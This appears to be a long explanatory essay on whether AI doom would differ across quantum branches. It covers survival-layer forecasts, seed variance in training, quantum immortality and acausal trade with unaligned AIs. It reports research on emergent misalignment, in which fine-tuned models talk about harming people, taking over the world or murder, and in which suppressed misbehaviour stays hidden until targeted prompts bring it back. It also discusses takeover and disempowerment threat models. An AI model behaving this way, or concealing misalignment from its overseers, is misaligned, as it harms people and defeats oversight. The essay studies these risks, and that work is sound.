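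Matolcsi asked in his original post why anyone should count branches from the present and not from 200 years ago. Soares went back about 12,000 years and doubted that even 1 percent of the branches since then survive if our own civilization fails. He thought, roughly, that one would have to go back at least a generation and hope that changes in the weather led to a population unusually good at meeting this challenge. He expected very few populations to be good enough.

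None of these figures comes from a calculation, and 1 percent would be far more weight than $2^{-75}$. But over the last 12,000 years, quantum events could have replaced every person alive and probably every country, so Soares's doubt about that period can't rest on a belief that noise has little effect. If hardly any of the resulting societies would survive AI, the reason must be something they share, such as human nature or the difficulty of alignment.

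## How much of the uncertainty concerns facts already fixed

Soares, Matolcsi and Greenblatt argued mostly about survival as a whole. Breaking a forecast into parts makes it easier to judge how much is already fixed. For example, whether there is a scientific barrier to superhuman AI is already fixed, but chance could easily decide whether an AI causes an alarming accident next year.

### Four layers of protection

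Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AIs do have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

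They treat these stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. To estimate P(doom), they multiply the probability that there is no technical plateau by the probability that, if there is none, there is no cultural plateau either, and so on through alignment and oversight. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, with humanity surviving as soon as one lands heads.

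By doom they mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. They exclude cases where AI takes political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. On that point their definition is narrower than the one used so far, which includes any permanent loss of control.

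The results vary enormously. A strong optimist who gives each layer a 90 percent chance of holding gets a P(doom) of 0.01 percent. A pessimist who gives each layer 10 percent gets 66 percent, and someone who gives each layer 50 percent gets 6.25 percent. A hesitant pessimist who puts every layer somewhere between 5 and 25 percent ends up between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper has 24 percent for the lower figure, but four layers that each fail 75 percent of the time give 32.)

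Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because every survival story faces serious obstacles, and they think P(doom) is at least about 5 percent. Even someone who is 80 percent sure of a plateau of one kind or the other must be more than 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5 percent.

### Simulated worlds that are not branches

In Joe Carlsmith's model, six steps must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Alex Bates used this model in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to examine what happens if a forecaster is unsure about the probability of each step. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened.

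| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
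| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The third step was included because Bates was interested only in AI that is out of control, not in people who misuse it. The product of the averages is 18.7 percent. When Bates asked people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2 percent.

Bates thought these single figures were misleading, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. For each simulated world, a computer picks one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers. One world might combine Alice's figure for the incentives with Bob's for the difficulty of alignment. Bates generated 5,000 of these worlds. The risk was below 3 percent in just over half of them and at least 50 percent in about 5 percent of them. The mean risk was about 9.6 percent, but Bates's preferred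 average, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6 percent.

Low-risk worlds are so common because a low answer for one step makes the whole product low, and no other answer can raise it. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and even a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that product unchanged.

Readers objected to presenting 1.6 percent as the community's best estimate. In 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds the risk was above 35 percent, so those worlds alone contribute at least $0.076 \times 0.35$, or 2.7 percent, to the average risk. The readers were right, because a credence is the mean of the possible risks. Someone who trusted the simulation should therefore have a credence in doom of about 9.6 percent. Bates replied that the distribution mattered more than the choice of average.

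Another reader questioned mixing different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps a 10 percent chance and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94 percent, so their forecasts average 47 percent. If a computer picks between their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6 percent. Mixing makes sense only if someone who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the others. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the survey's mean rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent.

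A third objection was that catastrophe in the model requires six things to go wrong. If survival instead required many things to go right, the same arithmetic would probably produce mostly high-risk worlds.

Bates's worlds are draws from a set of uncertain probabilities, so they would not be branches even with a perfect survey and a perfect model. The simulation measures how much people disagree, not how uncertain they are about $w$. If Bates had asked 42 people whether digit $10^{100}$ of pi is even, everyone would have said 50 percent, and the method would have produced 5,000 identical worlds, each with a 50 percent chance, although the digit is even in all branches or in none. If people disagreed about a quantum coin because some of them distrusted its maker, the worlds would differ widely even if the coin was fair.

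In reply to a reader, Bates gave an example in which the two do match. A house has a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician called Smith did the wiring, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. Who did the wiring is already settled, but whether the house catches fire is a matter of chance. The survey answers don't separate these two kinds of uncertainty. The 57 percent figure for an AI gaining power until it disempowers humanity could mean that this would happen in 57 percent of branches, or that people don't know whether any society like ours could stop such an AI.

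Bates mainly advised spending more on finding out whether the risk is low or high. That is good advice if people disagree mostly about facts that are already fixed, because research can uncover those.

### Settled layers and layers of chance

The layers in *AI Survival Stories* have the same ambiguity. A layer with a 50 percent chance of holding might hold in half of the branch weight, or it might hold in either all branches or none.

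The table shows what the person who gives every layer 50 percent should believe about $w$, depending on which layers she thinks are settled at the branch point. It assumes that she considers the settled layers independent, and that each of the other layers holds in half of the branches that depend on it.

| Settled layers | Possible values of $w$ | $r$ | Expected survival weight if our own branch is doomed |
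|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Technical plateau | 0.88 or 1, with even odds | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Technical plateau and alignment | 0.75 (25% likely) or 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| All except the cultural plateau | 0.50 (12.5% likely) or 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0 (6.25% likely) or 1 | 1 | 0 |

Her P(doom) is 6.25 percent in every row, but her branch correlation is only 0.20 when two of the four layers are settled and 0.47 when three are. This is because one layer left to chance is enough to save half of the branches, even if the other three have failed.

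It takes much less to overdetermine survival than doom. Nearly all branches survive if even one layer of protection holds in nearly all of them, whereas nearly all are doomed only if every layer fails in nearly all of them. Someone who thinks doom is overdetermined therefore has to explain why, for example, a ban would almost never happen or almost never last.

Her correlation would be higher if one settled fact could defeat several layers at once. Cappelen and colleagues say, for example, that if AIs have strategic reasons for conflict with humanity, they will be harder to align and to oversee.

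### Which layers vary between branches

Whether AI will hit a technical plateau is almost entirely fixed already. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the possibilities that superintelligence is impossible, that larger language models never learn to plan, and that developers run out of human data. If it is possible to build a machine that threatens humanity, people will work out how at different times in different branches. But over a few thousand years, they would probably work it out in nearly every branch unless a ban or a disaster stopped them.

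A ban depends much more on chance. It could come about because people become convinced that AI is too dangerous, because AIs persuade us, or because of accidents. An accident would have to alarm people without killing everyone. AI would also have to be clearly to blame, and the problem would have to be hard for developers to fix. Whether such an accident happens in time could easily differ between branches that split this year.

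How people respond to accidents may be more predictable. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the use of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States, but governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year. A ban on AI would also have to last, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of their examples of learning from accidents has shaped a technology for a thousand years. If all bans eventually collapse, luck with accidents changes only when doom happens.

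Oversight is a strange case, because many small chances can add up to a nearly certain result. Suppose the probability $q$ of a fatal failure is the same every year. After 3,000 years, the survival weight is

$$w = (1-q)^{3000}.$$

If $q$ is 1 percent, $w$ is about $10^{-13}$. If $q$ is 0.1 percent, $w$ is 0.05, and if $q$ is 0.001 percent, $w$ is 0.97. Only values of $q$ between about 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 650 put $w$ between 0.01 and 0.99. Each failure is an accident that happens in some branches and not in others, but if a forecaster can't tell whether $q$ is 1 percent or 0.001 percent, almost all of her uncertainty is about $q$. If $q$ depends on stable things, such as how reliable human institutions can be, that uncertainty is about facts already settled.

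Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to rise and fall as new AI abilities outpace old safety methods. They think that, given enough time, the dangerous periods would destroy us.

Alignment is the hardest layer to classify as already fixed or still open. Humanity needs only AI that has no reason to destroy us, even if its morals are imperfect. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that companies would settle for this. If the first very intelligent AIs left Earth without hurting anyone, developers would go back to building AIs they could use. That commercial pressure is probably much the same in all branches that split recently, but a particular AI's goals might depend on accidents in its training.

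### Does the same training produce the same AI?

Researchers can test this by repeating a training run and changing only the random seed. If the model behaves the same way every time, its behaviour follows from the training plan and will be much the same in every branch where a company uses that plan.

Companies don't usually get their seeds from quantum devices, so several branches might use the same one. They would probably still end up with different models, because irregularities in the hardware can introduce small differences into ordinary training runs even when the seed is the same. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a neural network, slightly altered one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) reliably made the copies diverge. The effect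 faded quickly as training went on, and networks that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage of training, were far more stable.

Two models with different weights may still behave alike. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size was trained with ten random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was similar across seeds, with only two outliers, both at the largest size. But models with the same accuracy often got different questions right. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally popular options, two such models would give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

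Differences between training runs can be much larger when a model faces an unfamiliar kind of problem. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT and fine-tuned each one, meaning they trained it further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small component that gave the final answer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences that exposed a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. On sentences of this type, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

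*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the 100 models fell into two distinct groups, one that used grammar and one that used something like the shortcut. This sort of result would make alignment vary between branches. A company could run its usual tests and still not know which kind of model it had.

Some apparent differences between runs are noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rates on the test had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the standard deviation of real differences in ability was only about 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences in ability.

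Whether the seed matters can also depend on how close a model is to learning something. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each version on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, most of the models failed even to answer in the right format. At 10 percent, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. Above 20 percent, all 80 succeeded. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10 percent.

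The curve of survival weight against difficulty has the same shape, and the outcome depends on luck only near the middle. In these experiments, though, a model goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success when its developers change the data by a factor of about four.

### When training makes a model broadly hostile

The most relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to answer unrelated questions by talking about harming people and taking over the world.

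Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared a version of each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and scored both from 0 to 10 for alignment. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, one model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described a murder.

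Two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. If someone picks one of these models without knowing which type it is, the chance that a given run makes it misaligned is 7 in 24, or 29 percent. If that run does, the chance that the other run does too is 4 in 7, or 57 percent. The same formula as for two branches gives a correlation of about 0.4 between the two seeds.

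Twelve models are too few for a reliable figure, and 0.4 is probably too low. The three models that counted as misaligned with only one seed also got worse with the other, but not by a statistically significant amount. For instance, the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model worsened by 2.06 points with one seed and 0.99 with the other. The seed had more effect on how much a model worsened than on whether it worsened.

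Other results suggest that the outcome depends mainly on the plan. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) changed during training. They found no run that learned the bad advice equally well and was clearly better behaved in general. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), versions of a model fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data were misaligned in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of their answers to test prompts. Neither experiment compared different seeds, so they are only indirect evidence about chance.

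### When developers change the plan

Deliberate changes to training can make much more difference than the seed. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the problem by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task. With one seed, the largest model had learned 93 percent of the task and was still safe after 8 of 40 training steps. When to stop still depended on the seed, since another model was safe until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other.

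*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few good examples appeared to remove it almost immediately. After the researchers evened out superficial differences between the good and bad examples, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

Outsiders can't access GPT-4o's intermediate versions, so Schreiber and Goldstein greatly reduced its learning rate instead of stopping training early. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment while keeping 98 percent of the model's performance on the task. They also discuss inoculation prompting, which alters the training data to suppress unwanted behaviour. It reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from about 20 to about 3 percent, but much of the bad behaviour was only hidden,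 and targeted prompts could still bring it back.

Extending any of these findings to superhuman AI is risky. Van der Wal and colleagues studied models that are tiny by today's standards, and the effect of size is not simple. Zhao and colleagues' larger models were more consistent, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. Developers can correct only the failures they notice. McCoy and colleagues found the shortcut because they knew the right answers and where to look, and people overseeing a superhuman AI may not know either.

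The experiments show that a choice matters, but not that it varies between branches. They establish how a model will probably behave if developers train it in a particular way, and that relationship is much the same in every branch. Anthropic and OpenAI may train their models differently, but each may use its own method in nearly every recent branch.

Even if careful training would prevent doom, $w$ could be close to 0, because competition might push companies into ordinary training in nearly every branch.

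## Whether a quantum risk differs from a logical risk of the same size

A person facing a 50 percent risk of doom should be 50 percent confident that she will live, whether doom occurs in half of the quantum branches or depends on an unknown logical fact. It is therefore not obvious that she should care which kind of risk she faces, or pay to exchange one for the other.

### Armstrong's bombs

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong posed this problem on LessWrong in *Quantum versus logical bombs* (2013). A madwoman has built a doomsday machine containing a supercomputer that will calculate digit $10^{100}$ of pi. Unless the digit is 0, the machine will end all life, painlessly and immediately. The risk is therefore 90 percent. For €5, the reader can replace the computer with a quantum trigger that spares humanity in branches with one tenth of the total weight.

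Armstrong wrote that anyone who treats branch weight exactly like probability has no reason to pay for the quantum trigger. Strict total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, tend to value a tenth of the weight exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of all of it. They would even change a quantum trigger back to a logical one for €5. But Armstrong expected most people to buy the quantum trigger, because risking the total destruction of humanity seems much worse than reducing its weight by a factor of ten, which nobody could detect.

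Armstrong then made the offer worse: the quantum trigger might save only 1/20 of the weight, or 1/10,000. He asked at what point a person would refuse, since someone who never refuses would accept the offer however little weight survived.

One commenter replied by imagining that humanity lives on ten planets and someone must choose between a 90 percent logical risk of losing all ten and the certain loss of nine. Another thought that planets differ importantly from branches because they can communicate, which would have huge effects in the long run. A third would rather lose the nine planets, reasoning that the first tenth of humanity adds more value to an empty universe than the other nine tenths add after it. This commenter was less sure about branches, because we often choose between possible universes but hardly ever think about which multiverse we would prefer, and because it seemed weird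 to care about the exact mechanism that sets off a bomb.

Someone else objected that something had "gone terribly wrong" if ethical decisions depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. One reply asked about a colony ship that travels so far away that nobody on Earth can ever hear from it again. Most of us would still care whether its passengers lived. The critic answered that we have good evidence that the ship exists, but no comparable evidence for other branches. This is a reason to pay less for the quantum trigger, because if there is only one world, the two triggers are equally dangerous and a buyer has wasted €5.

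### How much a thin branch is worth

Anyone who can say how much she values each amount of surviving weight can answer Armstrong's question about where to stop. Let $V(w)$ be the value of a survival weight $w$, with $V(0)=0$ and $V(1)=1$. The logical trigger gives a 10 percent chance that everyone survives, which is worth 0.1. A quantum trigger that saves a weight of $q$ is worth $V(q)$. Ignoring the €5, she should switch if $V(q)$ is more than 0.1.

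The table shows where four people stop and how much each values a 50 percent quantum risk. All four value a 50 percent logical risk at 0.5.

| Value of survival weight $w$ | Worth of a 50% quantum risk | Smallest $q$ worth accepting in place of Armstrong's logical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0.50 | 1/10 |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 0.71 | 1/100 |
| $\sqrt[4]{w}$ | 0.84 | 1/10,000 |
| 1 if any branch survives | 1 | No limit |

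The person in the first row values branches in proportion to their weight. Only the average of $w$ matters to her, so she is indifferent between quantum and logical risks of the same size. The others prefer the quantum risk. The person in the second row would even accept a drop in her chance of being alive tomorrow from 10 percent to slightly above 1 percent to make sure that somebody survives in some branch. Someone who cares most that doom never happens in any branch would prefer the logical risk.

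The person in the last row has little reason to pay for the quantum trigger. One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that quantum events will make the supercomputer report a 0 by mistake in a tiny share of the branches. Humanity survives in those branches whatever the true digit is, so she already has what she wants. Another commenter noted that this argument assumes very thin branches are stable enough to contain people, which is false under some physicists' theories. She has a reason to pay only if she cares how much weight survives and values the first small part of it far more than the rest.

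A person with such values also has to decide which branches to count. Another commenter pointed out that nobody ever built the machine in many branches. Suppose that, counting from 1900, branches with the machine make up only 1 percent of the total weight, and humanity is safe in the other 99 percent. For someone who values $\sqrt{w}$, the quantum trigger is better by 0.22 if she counts only branches that split after the machine was ready, but by about 0.000001 if she counts from 1900. Her decision therefore depends on how much she cares about people she cannot affect. A person who values $w$ itself avoids this problem, because the other branches add the same amount to both options.

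Valuing branches in proportion to their weight has problems of its own. In *Another problem with quantum measure*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which the weight of our whole universe grows by 50 percent a day, with no observable effect. Someone who values raw weight should keep postponing every pleasure, because the same pleasure will count 58 times as much in ten days. Commenters objected that physicists set the total weight to 1, so doubling it everywhere would change nothing. Someone who values shares of the total, which $w$ measures, would have no reason to postpone anything.

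A more basic worry is whether branch weight should be treated as probability at all. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that the Born rule cannot be derived from many worlds. If they are right, the case for valuing branches by weight fails. But many worlds would then also fail to explain the results of experiments, and without many worlds there is no reason to prefer Armstrong's quantum trigger.

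### Splitting the timeline on purpose

One of Armstrong's commenters suggested a cheaper way to guarantee survivors. The reader could use a quantum random number generator to create a 1 percent chance of buying the trigger. At least a thousandth of the weight would then survive, and the reader would pay the €5 in only 1 percent of branches.

In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), Nuño Sempere proposed using quantum randomness to make real decisions. He acknowledged that randomising small choices this way would achieve nothing. If a quantum device picks the colour of a house, the colour will differ between branches, but an AI that kills everyone in one branch will almost certainly do so in the others.

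Sempere therefore wanted to randomize events important enough to make the risks in different branches less correlated. If two branches each have a 50 percent risk and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75 percent. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the chance is 50 percent. Sempere said this would not increase the total weight of the survivors or anyone's own chance of living.

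Sempere suggested, for example, that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, could let a quantum device decide whether to invest in OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had asked his Twitter followers whether to sell some of his shares, could have used one to decide on a $10 billion sale. That sale alone would probably not affect the risk of extinction, but Sempere hoped that many such changes would add up. He thought it might cost less than $10 million to start supplying quantum random numbers to popular websites or cryptocurrency contracts, which could influence the actions of many people.

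Whether the 75 percent figure is right depends on what could make the branches fail. Suppose a government can carry out only one of two plans for surviving AI, and gives each plan a 50 percent chance of working. Whether a plan works is already settled and is the same in every branch that follows it. The government can choose a plan itself or let a quantum coin toss decide, so that half of the branch weight follows each plan.

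| Relation between the plans | Chance of any survivors if the government chooses | Chance of any survivors with the quantum coin | Average survival weight either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one works | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Each works or fails independently | 50% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Both work or both fail | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

The last row describes plans that face the same fixed obstacle. For example, one plan might put all AI research in a government laboratory and the other might leave it to companies that inspect each other's models, but both might depend on people being able to tell when an AI is lying. If nobody can do this with a superhuman AI, the two halves of the branch weight will end the same way despite their very different politics, so tossing the coin gains nothing.

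Randomizing also has a drawback if one plan is better. Suppose the plans are independent, and the government thinks one has a 60 percent chance of working and the other 40 percent. The coin raises the chance of any survivors from 60 to 76 percent, but it lowers each person's chance of living from 60 to 50 percent. Sempere listed this as a downside, since people often know which option is best.

He later added a note saying he was "no longer as excited", and quoted two comments. In one, the commenter thought it astronomically unlikely that splitting the timeline would determine whether any branch survived, because there are so many branches already. In the other, the commenter noted that molecular noise already changes who is born, and expected histories to differ substantially within a few hundred years at most, without anyone using a quantum device.

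These objections don't rule out every use of the coin, since a large decision might go the same way in nearly all recent branches without it. But decisions usually go the same way because the reasons for them are strong, and the coin would then make people act against good reasons in half of the branches by weight. The coin also makes it more likely that some large share of branches is doomed. If exactly one plan works, the chance of this rises from 50 to 100 percent. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival somewhere is good in itself would have to explain why its extinction somewhere is not just as bad in itself.

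### What a survivor can infer

Whether a risk is logical or quantum can also affect what people conclude from still being alive. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin describe a man who doesn't know the tenth digit of pi, guesses it, and goes to sleep. While he sleeps, someone tosses seven quantum coins. He lives if his guess is right or all seven land heads. Otherwise someone kills him before he wakes.

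His guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and seven heads have a chance of 1 in 128. Imagine 12,800 people who do this with different digits. About 1,280 guess right, and all of them wake up. Of the 11,520 who guess wrong, about 90 wake up because of the coins. So 1,280 of the 1,370 survivors, or 93.4 percent, guessed right. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{awake}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,\ell},$$

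where $\ell$ is the probability of waking up after a wrong guess. With $\ell = 1/128$, the answer is 0.934.

Now suppose the sleeper believes in quantum immortality, the idea that a person should always expect to find himself alive, because he always survives in some branch and cannot experience the others. According to a biographer quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's "Many-Worlds" Multiverse* (2023), Everett believed this about himself.

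This belief creates a puzzle. An ordinary sleeper has a 10.7 percent chance of waking up with 93.4 percent confidence in his guess, and an 89.3 percent chance of dying, in which case his guess was wrong. The weighted average is 10 percent, which is his credence when he goes to bed. The believer thinks he has no chance of dying, so nothing offsets the 93.4 percent. If he is certain to wake up that confident, he ought to be that confident when he goes to bed, even though going to bed gives him no evidence about pi.

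He can avoid this conclusion by keeping his credence at 0.1 even after he wakes up. The digit is the same in every branch, so he wakes up in all of them if he guessed right and in 1/128 of them if he guessed wrong. He expected to find himself awake in either case, so for him $\ell$ is 1, and the formula gives 0.1. He should therefore think it 90 percent likely that the coins saved him. Miller and Turchin discuss this reasoning as a counterargument and point out that it makes probabilities depend on how a person came to be in his situation.

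Suppose the sleeper can arrange to bet €1 at even odds, when he wakes up, that his guess was wrong. If he values his future selves by weight, this is a bad bet, because he loses €1 with probability 0.1 and wins €1 with probability $0.9/128$, or 0.007, for an average loss of about 9 cents. If he cares only about how his survivors do, however little they weigh, he expects to win with probability 0.9, for an average gain of 80 cents. So the choice between 0.93 and 0.1 raises the same issue as Armstrong's bombs, which is whether a low-weight branch matters as much as a high-weight one.

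### From the sleeper to AI doom

Miller and Turchin apply the puzzle to someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is wrong about AI risk, in which case he is wrong in every branch. He also thinks there is a 1 in 128 chance that humanity gets extremely lucky, which depends on quantum events. If he is sure that he will survive, he has to ask which of the two will save him.

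They see three ways for him to respond. He can give up on estimating such probabilities, or ignore quantum immortality. He can accept the Bayesian answer and conclude that AI risk is probably low, just as the sleeper would conclude that he knows a digit of pi. Or he can expect to see signs now of the luck that will save him later, which they call a "future anthropic shadow". Their example is a growing risk of a war over Taiwan that would cause a chip shortage and slow AI down. They take this last option seriously because they find the other two unsatisfactory. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who holds both beliefs must reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning about the likely cause of his survival.

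They think the answer could affect investments, because an investor benefits from a long-term investment only if humanity survives. If the pessimists are right about how powerful AI will become and humanity survives by luck, shares in a company such as Microsoft could do very well. If humanity survives because AI turns out weaker than the pessimists feared, those shares would be a worse choice.

All these inferences assume that survival is certain. One commenter compared this assumption to a genie's promise of immortality. Someone who received that promise would have learned something about the future, so he could sensibly bet on a war in Taiwan using Bayes' rule alone. Many worlds does not guarantee survival in any branch of appreciable weight. It implies only that low-weight branches with survivors probably exist, and they would exist whether or not a war was likely.

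Even a believer in quantum immortality can't conclude that humanity will survive. A follow-up post, *Quantum immortality and AI risk* (2025), points out that AI might kill everyone except the believer. He might survive in the ruins because the AI stopped working, or it might keep him alive for experiments or as a hostage.

The usual rule applies unless we assume that survival is certain. For example, the earlier forecaster who gave alignment a 20 percent chance of being easy should raise that estimate to 96 percent if humanity survives. A believer who was certain of seeing humanity survive would stay at 20 percent. Neither learns anything from survival until the danger has passed.

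### The dispute over quantum immortality

Mallah (2009) makes the most direct objection to quantum immortality in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*. He argues that if a quantum device has an even chance of killing someone, the amount of consciousness that person has across all branches is half as large afterwards. The deaths do not make the survivors more numerous or more real. Turchin, in *Forever and Again*, replies that timelines could merge and make up for the loss. This depends on a theory of identity that counts copies of a person as the same person.

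*Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* objects instead that the person deciding whether to take the risk is alive now and is entitled not to want to die, even if future survivors approve of the risk. The post compares those survivors to people who have taken a pill that gives them violent diarrhoea and also convinces them that taking it was a good idea.

A commenter on Miller and Turchin's post made fun of the idea that death is special by comparing it to a silly theory about fedoras. Someone who has never been given a fedora could suppose that he can only experience branches where he doesn't get one, and everything he has seen so far would fit that theory.

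O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that critics can reject quantum immortality, but that doing so has drawbacks. He is addressing followers of Everett who want to believe in very little besides the quantum state. He names Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Wallace and, perhaps, David Papineau.

Papineau holds that surviving a quantum suicide experiment (in which a quantum event decides whether the experimenter dies) is not evidence for many worlds. Many worlds guarantees that there will be a survivor, but the survivor also learns that she is the one who survived, which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. O'Brien compares this with an argument about the constants of physics, which seem to have just the values that life requires. Some philosophers explain this by supposing that there are many universes, and that we could only find ourselves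 in one that allows life. Others, including Roger White, object that other universes don't make it any more likely that this one would allow life. O'Brien thinks Papineau's argument is sound if and only if White's is, although Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all treated the many-universe explanation as viable. He also thinks Papineau's argument needs a fact, beyond any physical or psychological facts, about which future person is really "me". Carroll explicitly denies that there are such facts.

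On whether a person should expect to survive, Carroll argues that the branches where she dies are as much a part of her future as the others. If she loses a dollar in one branch, it is no comfort that another version of her wins a million. O'Brien replies that the Born rule answers the question of what will happen, but a person can also ask what her living successors will experience. Branches with no living successors are irrelevant to that second question, much as childless futures are irrelevant when someone asks what kind of home she could give a child. O'Brien sees no way to prove that caring only about the second question is irrational, unless critics add a new rule about what people ought to value or accept hidden facts about identity.

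O'Brien supports this with a story in which humanity comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor. After decades of use, physicists learn that each reactor should be constantly triggering vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Everyone should have died long ago, and scientists eventually agree that people remember only the branches where they were lucky. O'Brien expects that the survivors would stop being afraid and come to believe in quantum immortality, and he takes this as a reason to prefer it. But when the reactors were first switched on, nearly all of the quantum weight of the future lay in branches with no people, and only survivors in the remaining branches can form an opinion. The story is therefore better evidence about how survivors would feel than about whether it was wise to run the reactors.

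O'Brien's defence also has limits that matter for AI. He applies it only to the value a person gets from her own experiences, and accepts that someone who cares about her family may want to know what will happen in all the branches. Most people who worry about AI doom care about others too. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also deals only with deaths that come at the moment the branches split, so nobody is left wondering whether she is already in a doomed branch. According to Mallah, even the physicist Max Tegmark, whom O'Brien counts as a supporter of quantum immortality, thinks a quantum suicide experiment works only if the victim dies before she can become aware that she is doomed. But people could spend weeks or years in a branch where AI had already doomed them, and many of them would know it.

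## Whether surviving branches could pay for doomed ones

If AI dooms humanity in some branches and not in others, the survivors might control many galaxies, while the people in the doomed branches need only one planet. Matolcsi proposed that the survivors spend a little of their wealth on helping them. The branches no longer affect each other, so the survivors can't send anything across. They could instead build things in their own branches that the AIs in doomed branches want, such as paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal), in return for those AIs sparing people.

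Researchers call this acausal trade. The traders can't communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose Anna wants the world to contain more pear trees and Ben wants it to contain more apple trees. They live on islands that will never be in contact, and Anna's soil suits apples while Ben's suits pears. If each can predict the other well enough, Anna will plant apples because she expects Ben to plant pears only if she plants apples. Both get more of the trees they want.

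### Ten planets for one

In Matolcsi's plan, people in the surviving branches, who have an aligned superintelligent AI, run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are so realistic that a young AI inside one can't tell that it is simulated. Eventually an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world. If it leaves the people there alone and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the survivors give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on. It has to change its code before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.

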